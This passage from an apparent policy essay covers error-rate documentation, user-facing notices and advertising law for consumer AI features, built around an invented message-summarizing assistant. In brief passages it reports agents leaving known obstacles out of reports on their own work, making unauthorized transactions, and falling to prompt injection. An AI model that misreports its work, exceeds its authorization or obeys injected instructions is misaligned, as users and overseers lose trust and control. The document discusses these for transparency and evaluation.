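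The unit used to report an error rate should match the user's decision. Someone deciding whether to open a group chat needs the error rate for group chats, much as a passenger needs the record of a particular flight. Someone deciding whether to turn the feature on would learn more from the chance of an error in a day.

An auditor should obtain the product as an ordinary customer would, which makes it harder for the developer to supply a special version. The auditor should also write its own reference answers. The stress flag would be harder to audit than the summaries, because the auditor would have to follow volunteers for many evenings.

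The correction procedure has to cover both mistakes in the original test and changes to the product. Hyundai and Kia could calculate what their error cost owners because each missing mile per gallon meant buying a known amount of extra fuel. A missed lift home has no comparable dollar value, and many AI features are free. A developer could still be required to replace the figure wherever it appears, tell existing users what was wrong, and retest after significant updates.

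## Writing the product documentation

Most consumer AI features have no official test or tolerance, so developers choose which figures to document. The published figure closest to a chatbot's everyday error rate is more than a year old. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from August 2025, covers ChatGPT's real traffic with web search turned on:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
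|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5, faster version | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The chart contains much of what a user would want. It covers the model with its search tool, separates major errors from the rest, and counts correct claims, so users can see if a model avoids mistakes by writing less. The faster GPT-5 made fewer correct claims per response than GPT-4o, so shorter answers may explain part of its lower rate of major errors. The chart doesn't show how many responses OpenAI checked or what made an error "major".

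OpenAI has since moved toward harder tests. In December 2025, its card for GPT-5.2 still reported results on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the models that ChatGPT introduced on 6 August, uses three sets of prompts: conversations heavy in facts, conversations in which users had flagged an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. An AI grader with web access looks for errors. OpenAI reports the share of claims and the share of responses that contain one, but warns that the values "do not reflect production prevalence". For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, OpenAI tested only conversations that users had flagged, though it also checked whether the model repeated the exact error the user had reported. The contents list of *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), OpenAI's card from October, includes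 only this test under hallucinations.

OpenAI says it tests on hard cases because they make progress easier to detect, but the results don't show users how often ChatGPT is wrong. They can also differ from results in live use. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of the August model's messages complied with OpenAI's policies, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. Yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the new model online. The company evidently measures live use, but the card gives no rates from it.

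Anthropic's cards include closed-book questions, which a model answers without looking anything up. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more right and more wrong answers. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. These results can help developers choose a model, but they don't give the error rate of a Claude app that can search the web.

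Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists hallucinations among the limitations that the model "may exhibit" but gives no rate. It states that the model's knowledge reaches March 2026 in some domains and only January 2025 in others, without naming the domains. Google does measure factual accuracy elsewhere. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% on FACTS Search, a test of factual answers written with a search tool, according to CCStartup, while the model's card mentioned hallucinations once.

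Apple's 2024 technical paper on its foundation models covers a feature much like the invented assistant's. It reports how often human graders rated summaries of emails, messages and notifications good or poor. A breakdown by feature is more useful to phone owners than a general benchmark score. But a "poor" rating covers more than factual mistakes, and the paper predates the summaries' public release and Apple's later changes to them.

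### Model cards and the indexes that score them

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany a trained model and give its intended uses, test conditions and results for different groups of people. Companies later added system cards, which also cover the safeguards and tools around the model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' limitations and their appropriate and inappropriate uses. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available without a card, a week after a spokesperson had called one "forthcoming". Cards have also grown longer and give more space to severe risks. OpenAI's August 2025 card has less than two pages on hallucinations and about 13 on biological, chemical and cybersecurity capabilities.

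*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose, with one point for each indicator met. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team added indicators, made several others harder to meet and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, so the drop doesn't prove that companies became more secretive. The index covers some models that their makers have since replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4.

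The AI Agent Index covers products instead of models. Its researchers examined 30 AI agents, which can take actions such as booking travel. They found formal safety and evaluation documents specific to the product for only four, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*. *AI Agent Safety Transparency Gap* (2026) reports that the researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no evidence of outside testing for 23. Developers may have run tests without publishing them, and the researchers may have missed some documents. They gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*.

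Neither index measures whether a product is accurate. A company could score highly on either without publishing an error rate for any consumer feature.

### Marketing and terms of service

Companies describe the same product very differently in their advertising and their contracts. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) presents ChatGPT as something a billion people use every week, including for "advice, and complex decisions". OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use told users not to treat its output as a sole source of truth. Microsoft's promotion of Copilot conflicts with its terms in a similar way. Mailchimp, an email marketing service, warns that its AI results may be imprecise or inappropriate and leaves customers to review them, according to AI Directory's summary of a TechCrunch report.

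A disclaimer that gives no error rate may protect the company in a dispute, but customers can't use it to decide how much output to check. A business might read every tenth AI-written email if 1% contain a material error, and every email if 10% do.

Announcements sometimes include figures without the context that the documentation provides. OpenAI's August post announced that responses with a factual error were about 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna, the new default for free users, than with the previous model. The post states that this result comes from financial, medical and legal prompts. The card published the same day shows that Luna's error rate fell by only about 30% on the other two sets of prompts. The post also omits the previous model's error rate. If half of that model's responses contained an error, a 62% reduction would leave errors in 19% of responses, but if one in ten did,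 it would leave them in about 4%.

### A completed disclosure

The next table compares a vague disclosure for the invented assistant with a usable one. All figures are invented, and the ranges in parentheses are 95% intervals.

| Field | Vague version | Usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | "Helps you stay on top of your day" | Deciding which messages to open first, and whether to silence notifications in the evening |
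| Excluded uses | "Not for critical decisions" | Open the message before acting on a payment, medicine or legal deadline. Do not use the stress flag to diagnose illness or to assess an employee, student or insurance customer. |
| Version and date | "Latest version" | Version 2.0. Summaries from 1 to 14 September 2026; user study and stress test in October 2026 |
| Sample | "Extensively tested" | 1,000 random summaries, one per user (4,000 users invited, 1,000 agreed); 200 users in the user study; 1,000 evenings in the stress test |
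| Error definition | "Accuracy" | A wrong time, place, amount or name, or a reversed meaning. Two people graded each summary and a third settled disagreements. |
| Error rate | "Highly accurate" | 4.0% of summaries (3.0% to 5.4%): one-to-one messages 2.0%, emails 4.7%, group chats 8.0% |
| Severity | "Occasional minor mistakes" | 12 of the 40 errors could have cost money or left someone waiting: 1.2% of summaries (0.7% to 2.1%) |
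| Abstentions | Not mentioned | The assistant summarizes every message. It gives no stress estimate without heart-rate data, and the test left out those evenings. |
| Intent mismatch | "Shows you what matters" | 15% of summaries with no false statement left out something the user needed (10.7% to 20.6%) |
| Inferred state | "Detects stress with 90% accuracy" | 47% of stress flags were right (40% to 55%), in a test where 10% of evenings were stressful. The feature flagged 80 of 100 stressful evenings and 90 of 900 calm ones. |
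| Languages and groups | "Works for everyone" | Material errors in English 3.4% (2.4% to 4.8%), in Spanish 9.0% (4.8% to 16.2%). No stress results by age, sex or health. Not tested on under-18s. |
| Known failure conditions | "Results may vary" | Long group chats, messages that correct earlier ones, and exercise or a fever, which can trigger a false stress flag |
| Changes | "Improved accuracy" | Version 1.5 had material errors in 52 of 1,000 summaries. The test shows no clear change since then. |
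| Reporting an error | "Contact support" | Hold down the summary or flag, choose "Wrong" or "Missing something", and decide whether to attach the message |

The excluded uses have to be compatible with how the company sells the product. If the assistant's advertisements show a summary reminding someone to take their medicine, the developer can't credibly exclude medicines in the documentation. The developer also shouldn't use exclusions to drop errors from the count. The 4.0% includes every material error in the sample, whether or not the message concerned an excluded use.

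Abstentions need their own line because accuracy alone can hide a very large difference between products. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, two models answered the same factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older o4-mini looks slightly better on accuracy but was wrong nearly three times as often. A developer also has to state what the product does after it declines to answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests in which another model, Claude Opus 4.8, retried the questions that Claude Fable 5 refused. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the two models together scored 93.18%, compared with 55.56% when Fable 5's refusals counted as failures. If a consumer app passes refused questions to another model, its documentation should give the combined result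 and the share of questions passed on.

When a product acts on its user's behalf, misreading what the user wants can lead it to do something they didn't authorize. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports how often this happened in workplace tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions. Under the default policy on when to ask for confirmation, Astra made unauthorized transactions in 4.3% of the relevant tests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 7.4%. Without that policy, the rates were 6.8% and 38.0%. Sol's much higher rate without the policy shows why developers should test a feature with the same instructions it will have when customers use it. The tasks were adversarial, so these rates overstate the problem in everyday use, but few other published figures come as close to measuring whether an assistant did what its user meant.

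An agent's account of its own work can also mislead users. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that both November models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting what they had done. An agent's documentation should therefore state how often the agent reports a task as finished when it isn't.

The documentation should include results for groups even when the developer has too little data for a precise figure. In the specimen, the intervals for English and Spanish barely meet, so Spanish speakers have good reason to check more summaries. An average can also hide which topics cause trouble for one group. In OpenAI's August tests for users under 18, which also used difficult cases, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.99 on self-harm but 0.81 on eating disorders. A parent who saw only the average of its six scores, 0.90, would not know about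 that gap.

The developer leaves the claim "23% fewer errors" out of the entry on changes. Errors fell from 52 in version 1.5 to 40 in version 2.0, but that difference is 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way, so version 2.0 might be no better.

### Retesting after an update

Consumer AI products change too often for annual testing to be enough. OpenAI documented GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and updates to it on 7 and 29 October, according to the model's change log and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page. The assistant's developer should retest before release whenever it changes the model, the written instructions, the filters or the way it processes heart-rate data. It should also retest every few months even without an update, because the messages people send change over time.

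A retest can detect a change with fewer summaries if both versions work on the same messages. Suppose version 2.1 summarizes the 1,000 messages from the September test and makes 26 material errors instead of 40. If the two results came from separate samples, two equally accurate versions would differ by at least that much about 8% of the time. Because the messages are the same, the developer can see that version 2.1 fixed 18 of the old errors and introduced four new ones. If the update had made no difference to accuracy, each of these 22 changes would have been equally likely to be a fix or a new error, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about once in 230 tests. The developer can therefore be fairly confident that version 2.1 is better.

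The developer shouldn't publish 2.6% as the new error rate. Engineers who study the old failures will tend to fix errors on those particular messages, so the developer needs a fresh random sample for the published figure. Until it has one, the documentation should keep the 4.0%, labeled as the result for version 2.0.

Small changes, such as a new font for summaries, don't justify a full retest. For medium-sized changes, the developer could grade 200 summaries and run the full test if the result looks worse. That check would catch a large rise in the error rate, but not a rise from 4% to 5%.

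Companies also have to correct mistakes in the documentation itself. On 22 September, OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the test. Its change log gives the reason but not the old scores, so readers can't see how large the mistake was. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and two days later the card had a log of corrections. One entry corrects the setting at which the model did best on a business simulation from "max effort" to "high effort". Giving both the old and new values, as this entry does, lets readers who relied on the original judge whether the correction matters to them.

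### Who should check the figures

The team that built a feature shouldn't be the only one to grade it, because its members know which outputs they hoped to see. A separate team inside the company can run routine tests. For published figures, an outside auditor should check how the company chose the sample, regrade part of it, and confirm that customers have the version that was tested.

The auditor should spend most of its time on the summaries that the developer passed, since any missed errors are among them. If the auditor regrades 300 of the 960 passed summaries and finds no errors, the share of missed errors is likely below 1%, by the rule of three. The 960 would then likely contain at most about ten more errors, which would bring the error rate to 5.0%. If the auditor regraded only 100 and found no errors, there could still be up to about 29 more.

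The developer will normally pay for the audit, so it should agree before the results arrive that the auditor may publish them. Otherwise, it could commission several audits and release only the most favorable one.

### Developers' objections

None of the specimen's 14 fields reveals training data, model design or written instructions. These can be valuable trade secrets, and developers may argue that detailed documentation gives them away. The test messages should stay private, but an auditor can inspect them under a confidentiality agreement.

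Confidential reporting shouldn't replace published figures. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which reviews 13 organizations, warns that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly focus on disclosure "behind closed doors". Although a regulator can act on an error rate received in confidence, users can't use an undisclosed rate to decide whether to trust a summary.

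The risk of misuse is a better reason to withhold some details. A scammer who knew exactly which wording makes the assistant leave out a bank's fraud warning could exploit it. A list of the signals used to estimate age would help a 13-year-old pass as an adult. In both cases the developer can publish the failure rate and the general conditions in which the product fails, but withhold the exact wording or signals until it has fixed the weakness. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports success rates for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or message hijack an AI agent, without printing the attacks. On 1,810 attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated success rate over 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

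A figure from ordinary use, such as the specimen's 4.0%, can't describe any one person's use, which is why there are separate rates by type of message and language. Some developers will raise this as an objection, but it doesn't justify publishing only hard-case results, which describe ordinary use even less well. OpenAI's chart from August 2025 shows that a company can measure real traffic and still run harder tests to guide its research.

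Measuring real use requires access to private conversations. OpenAI uses de-identified conversations for some of its tests, but removing names from a family's group chat may not conceal its members' identities. The assistant's developer instead asked users for permission, and its documentation shows that only a quarter of those invited agreed.

The work is modest for a narrow feature. If a grader needs two minutes per summary, grading 1,000 summaries twice takes about 67 hours, plus time to settle disagreements. The stress test takes more work because the developer has to recruit people and question them over many evenings. A small company could start with 200 summaries. Eight material errors would still give a rate of 4%, but with an interval of 2.0% to 7.7%. The company could publish that interval and narrow it with later tests.

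## Writing the notice that users see

The assistant's documentation has 14 fields, but a lock screen has room for about a dozen words. Before choosing those words, the developer has to decide what users should do differently after reading them. Users might open the original message, choose another tool, or not rely on the feature at all.

### Why lower trust isn't the goal

Villegas Bravo (2024) argues in *Demystifying Generative AI Disclosures* that when a label makes people trust content less, it is "working as intended". This makes sense for the article's example, political advertisements that use AI to manipulate viewers, but less sense for a feature that is usually right. If a notice scared the invented assistant's users into ignoring 1,000 summaries, they would avoid 40 material errors but lose hundreds of useful summaries.

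A good notice makes people reject wrong answers more often than right ones. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measure this with a ratio:

appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice that people follow / share of bad advice that people follow

A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often. But the ratio doesn't show how much good advice they ignore. It is 2 whether they follow 90% of good advice and 45% of bad, or 20% of good and 10% of bad. Testers should therefore publish both percentages.

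### General warnings

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, June 2026), a research review, separates skepticism (realizing that an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (acting on it). It concludes that general warnings have the "weakest and most mixed effects" of the measures it examined. TechRepublic covered the review in July 2026 in *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say*.

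That conclusion rests on very few trials. Of the 18 studies in the review's table, only three tested a general warning or disclaimer. Ten of the 18 measured only reliance, so they can't show whether people overlooked a cue, dismissed it, or checked the answer and missed the error.

One of the three trials used ChatGPT's own warning. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, each with two possible diagnoses. After students chose one, they read feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other. Students who also saw the warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for the rest. But the 95% interval for the odds ratio was 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have halved the odds of a change or doubled them. Few students in either group followed the advice, so there was little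 for the warning to reduce.

Bo and colleagues got a better result on one of two tasks. Their 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities in pictures, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o, half of which was bad. On the logic questions, adding a sentence that told people to verify the advice raised the share of good advice they followed from 66% to 71% and cut the share of bad advice they followed from 56% to 44%. The ratio between the two shares rose from 1.17 to 1.62. On the estimates, the sentence made no clear difference to the ratio. The improvement on the logic questions may be due to chance, because it was the only significant one in 12 comparisons of the ratio.

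Blanchard and colleagues report that in the third trial, discrediting AI as a source made people more skeptical of AI in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims.

Moving a warning or printing it in bold may not help much either. *The Transparency Trap* asked 52 people to rate how strongly disclaimers influenced them, from 1 to 5, and found no significant effect of placement. Average ratings ranged from 3.12 with no disclaimer to 3.40 with bold text at the end. Since people reported moderate influence even when they saw no disclaimer, these ratings aren't a reliable guide to what works.

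Chatbots have largely dropped a more specific warning, that they aren't qualified to give medical guidance. EMARKETER's *Chatbots scale back their medical advice warnings* reports that researchers put 500 health questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, and the share of answers with this warning fell from 26% to 1%. Advice to see a doctor didn't count, so the newer models may still have been cautious in other ways. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn said that removing disclaimers makes people worry less about false advice and use the tools more. Given the trials above, restoring the warning might not change much.

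### Overall accuracy figures

An accuracy figure can help people choose between tools, as it did in Erlei and colleagues' simulated market, but it may matter less once they start using one. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, told 418 people in the United Kingdom how accurate a skin-cancer classifier was overall, then showed each of them 15 of its predictions. Participants' ratings didn't simply match the stated accuracy.

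Five groups also received different introductions. One group learned that blurring or rotating a photo could change the classifier's result. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction, but their main evidence is weak. They measured the gap between each person's trust and the classifier's performance, and for most of their measures that performance depended on which cases the person saw. The cases would therefore explain much of the variation in the gap even if everyone gave the same trust rating. In the raw trust ratings, the cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction another 5.4%.

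There is better evidence from medicine that figures help people. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch designed the "drug facts box", a short table that shows how often benefits and side effects occur with and without a drug. In two randomized trials published in 2009, American adults saw drug advertisements with either the usual small print or the box. In the first trial, 68% of people with the box chose the more effective of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those without it. In the second, 72% of people with the box correctly stated how much a statin reduced risk, compared with 9% of those without it.

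These effects are far larger than any chatbot warning has achieved. But the participants were in a study about drugs and had the tables in front of them, whereas phone users glance at a lock screen while doing something else. A table like this belongs on a setup screen or in the documentation.

### Confidence in individual answers

A product could also show users a confidence rating for each answer. These ratings are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that, for example, 80% of the answers rated at 80% are right. They discriminate if right answers get higher ratings than wrong ones. If 96% of an assistant's summaries were right and it rated every summary at 96%, its ratings would be calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide which summaries to check.

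*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read the models' explanations. Between a right answer and a wrong one, the models were more confident in the right one 75% to 78% of the time. People were more confident in the right one only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors.

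The gap narrowed when Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording ("I am not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") matched the model's confidence. However, people's own answers became no more accurate.

Small changes in wording can greatly change how much people rely on an answer. In Zhou, Hwang and colleagues' *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), 4% of people relied on an answer that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% on "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% on "I'm quite sure it's". In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues tested such phrases on 404 people answering medical questions. "I'm not sure, but..." made them agree with the system less and answer more accurately, while impersonal wording had a weaker effect.

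These experiments all used models that are now old, and newer tests are less encouraging. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no confidence information. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words. The shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The step-by-step scores cut the share of questions on which people opened a source link from 56% to 32%. No display improved accuracy, which stayed between 62% and 66%.

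*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each saw one chatbot answer about gardening, math or medicine, with a confidence label, a percentage, sources or no indicator. The indicators had small effects on first impressions, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. In earlier interviews with eight users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again.

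The confidence scores are also limited. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of answers wrong. To cut the error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers, it would have to discard more than half of its correct ones. If it attached warnings to the low-confidence answers instead, many of the warnings would appear on correct answers.

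Blanchard and colleagues see more promise in source links and in descriptions of where an AI tends to fail. Source links make checking easier and have reduced reliance on wrong answers. Descriptions of likely failures helped people catch errors in three kinds of task in a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong. Both approaches give users something to act on, though the evidence for them is still limited.

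### The case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider would expect most of these notices to fail. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book, they argue that people skip most disclosures, misunderstand many of those they read and rarely decide differently as a result. Each new notice also leaves people with less attention for the others. They think simpler wording doesn't solve this because the decisions themselves are complicated, and that lawmakers keep requiring disclosure because it looks cheap and provokes little opposition.

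Richard Craswell replied in 2013 that disclosure can also work by changing what sellers offer, even if few buyers read it. For example, many food makers changed their recipes when the US required labels to show trans fat from 2006. A developer that has to publish an 8% error rate for group chat summaries likewise has a reason to improve them. Ryan Bubb's 2015 review of the book argued that its evidence didn't justify giving up on disclosure in general.

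The drug facts box improved both understanding and choices, which supports Bubb's argument. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument applies better to the notice "AI can make mistakes" than to the box, and developers should expect little from that notice.

### Apple's news summaries

Apple tried several kinds of notice within a year. In November 2024, its summary of New York Times alerts read "Netanyahu arrested", but the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for his arrest. The false BBC headline about a murder suspect followed in December, and the BBC complained. In January 2025, another summary of BBC alerts described Luke Littler as the world darts champion before he had played the final. These summaries appeared under the news organizations' names and icons, so readers could easily blame the journalists.

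Apple first promised to make clearer which notifications were summaries. On 16 January 2025, it suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of iOS 18.3, and the public release followed later that month. The same update put the remaining summaries in italics. When iOS 26 brought news summaries back in September 2025, users could choose at setup which kinds of app to include. The news option carried a warning that summarizing may change a headline's meaning.

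Italics help readers who know the convention see that the BBC didn't write the words, but because every summary is italicized, they don't help anyone tell a false headline from a true one. The setup warning is better, since it names a specific failure while users can still decline the feature. But people may not remember it months later when a false headline appears. Only the suspension reliably protected readers, though it also removed all the correct news summaries.

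### Notices for the assistant

The developer of the invented assistant could divide its notices between setup and daily use:

| Moment | Notice |
|---|---|
| Turning on summaries | "AI writes these summaries. In our 2026 tests, about 4 in 100 got an important detail or the meaning wrong. About 14 in 100 more left out something the user needed." Buttons: "Use summaries", "Show first lines instead" |
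| Group chat on the lock screen | "AI summary of 12 messages. Open to check times and plans." |
| Any summary with a time, place or amount | No extra words. Tapping the detail opens the message it came from. |
| Turning on stress flags | "We estimate stress from your heart rate, typing and phone use. In our test, 10 evenings in 100 were stressful. We flagged 8 of them and missed 2. We also flagged 9 calm evenings. If you are rarely stressed, most of your flags will be wrong." |
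| Stress flag | "Stressful evening? About half of these flags are wrong. Silence notifications?" Buttons: "No", "Yes, except family" |

The figures appear at setup, when people are deciding whether to use a feature and have time to read. They show failures because "96% accurate" draws attention away from the errors. They all use a base of 100 because Stefania Pighin and colleagues found in 2011 that people judge a risk to be larger when it is written as "1 in X" than when it is written with a fixed base. The figure of 14 in 100 is rounded from the user study's estimate of 144 omissions per 1,000 summaries.

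The lock screen shows a warning only for group chats, to limit repetition. At 20 summaries a day, a warning on every summary would appear 600 times a month, 576 of them on summaries without a material error. If a fifth of the summaries are of group chats, as in the test, the group-chat warning would appear 120 times a month. About 110 of those would still be false alarms, so the warning has to be short and users have to be able to check a summary with a single tap. In Italy, the developer may also need a permanent warning like the ones chatbot companies have promised there.

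The stress flag also has to be brief because a user who really is stressed doesn't need a paragraph of statistics. UWM News (2026) reports on research into a different kind of message, the reminder that a chatbot isn't human. Such reminders may do more harm in emotionally intense conversations than in calmer ones, and the researcher Linnea Laestadius wants studies of when to send them and when to pause them. The button that exempts family also limits the damage from a wrong flag, even if the user doesn't read the notice.

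### Testing the notices

The developer should test whether users open messages more often when the summary is wrong, since a notice that makes them open everything has only made the summaries pointless. Suppose that without a notice people open 30% of messages, whether or not the summary is right. A warning on every summary raises this to 40%. A warning only on group chats raises it to 80% for those and leaves the rest at 30%. For the 1,000 summaries in the invented test, the results would be:

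| Notice | Messages opened | Material errors caught, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 12 |
| On every summary | 400 | 16 |
| On group chats only | 400 | 20 |

Both notices cost users the same effort, but the narrower one catches more errors because 16 of the 40 are in group chats.

To find out what people really do, the developer could randomly assign 200 volunteers to each notice and give each of them 50 summaries of fictional messages, two of them wrong to match the real error rate of 4%. Bo et al. and Villavicencio et al. made half of the AI's answers wrong, which may have made people unusually suspicious. With 400 wrong summaries per notice, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share that people open, if responses are independent.

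The test should also last several weeks. Participants spent about 10 minutes in Bo and colleagues' experiment, 24 in Villavicencio and colleagues' and 34 in Ventura and colleagues', so none of these studies shows what people do when they see a notice for the hundredth time.

For the stress flag, the developer can ask volunteers how stressed they feel shortly before a flag is due, then compare how often they silence notifications after right and wrong flags. It should also ask how many of the next ten flags they expect to be right. If many answer nine, the wording has failed. If no notice helps people catch errors in group chats, the developer should change the feature, perhaps by showing the latest messages there instead of a summary.

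## Substantiating accuracy claims in advertising

The developer of the invented assistant tells users on the setup screen that about 4 in 100 summaries get an important detail or the meaning wrong. Its marketing team would rather advertise the assistant as "96% accurate". US federal law doesn't require the developer to publish either figure, but a developer that advertises one must be able to support what customers take it to mean.

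### How US deception law works

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC has applied the same test for deception since 1984, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). An advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably on a point that matters to their decisions. The FTC doesn't have to show that the advertisement fooled any particular customer, as the advocacy group Free Press (2026) notes, or that the company meant to deceive.

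The FTC first determines what claim a reasonable customer would take from an advertisement. "96% accurate" is an express claim. Placing it above a picture of a busy family group chat also implies that the figure holds for group chats. The FTC can rely on its own reading when an implied claim is reasonably clear. Otherwise, it needs outside evidence, such as a consumer survey, as Bilal Sayyed, a former director of the agency's policy office, explains in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026). A claim can be deceptive even if only a significant minority of reasonable customers misunderstand it. Slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" usually count as puffery, which is exaggeration that nobody takes literally.

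The claim must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about performance or safety are material, so an accuracy figure will nearly always qualify.

Finally, the company must have had a reasonable basis for the claim before making it. If the assistant's developer had advertised "96% accurate" in August 2026 and run its first test in September, the August advertisement would have been unlawful even though the test confirmed the figure. A company that advertises "tests show" must have at least the tests it mentions. When an advertisement doesn't mention specific evidence, the evidence required depends on the product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing and what experts in the field would expect. Accuracy claims for a tool that summarizes medical records therefore need much stronger evidence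 than claims for one that suggests recipes.

### When a true score misleads

In the September test, 98% of the assistant's summaries of one-to-one messages had no material error. An advertisement that printed "98% accurate" over a picture of a group chat would mislead readers, because errors are four times as common in group chats. Small print saying that the figure applies to one-to-one messages wouldn't fix this, because the FTC doesn't accept fine print as a correction for a prominent misleading impression. Adding "AI can make mistakes" wouldn't help either, since readers could still conclude that the error rate in group chats is 2%.

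Benchmark scores carry the same risk. Suppose the model in the assistant had scored 98% at summarizing news articles. The developer could advertise that as a score on news articles, but should first check whether people who see the advertisement still expect 98% on their own messages.

Workado advertised its AI Content Detector as "98 percent" accurate at telling whether a person or an AI had written a text. The FTC alleged in its complaint that independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. Someone who checked 1,000 such texts would expect 20 mistakes at the advertised rate and 470 at the tested rate.

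Workado had also claimed that the detector was trained on blogs, Wikipedia and essays. According to the complaint, quoted in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*, the model was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles. Workado hadn't built or trained the model, and hadn't tested whether the accuracy rate held for the marketing copy and other plain text its customers usually submitted. The 98% rate may have been accurate for scholarly abstracts. A company that builds a feature on someone else's model therefore needs to run its own test on the material its customers will use.

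The FTC made the order final on 21 August 2025. Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations, and it paid no fine. It may advertise the effectiveness of any AI detection product only if the claim is not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence. According to the FTC's announcement, Workado must also keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement. Fisher Phillips' *Government Puts AI Companies on Notice About Boastful Advertising* adds that the company must report to the FTC every year for four years.

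Workado must have the evidence when it first makes a claim and "each time such representation is made thereafter", according to the order's text in CyberScoop. This is demanding for a product that changes every few weeks, because an old test may no longer support the claim after a new model replaces the one tested.

The FTC also challenged IntelliVision, a facial recognition company, for advertising software with "zero gender or racial bias". It alleged that the company lacked adequate evidence for the claim, and made a consent order final in January 2025. An overall accuracy figure can't support a claim of equal performance across groups. The assistant's developer couldn't advertise "equally accurate in English and Spanish", because its test found material errors in 3.4% of English summaries and 9.0% of Spanish ones.

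### Pieces and the one-in-100,000 claim

States have their own deception laws, and Texas used its law to challenge an advertised hallucination rate. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarizes patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were giving Pieces patient data in real time. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000.

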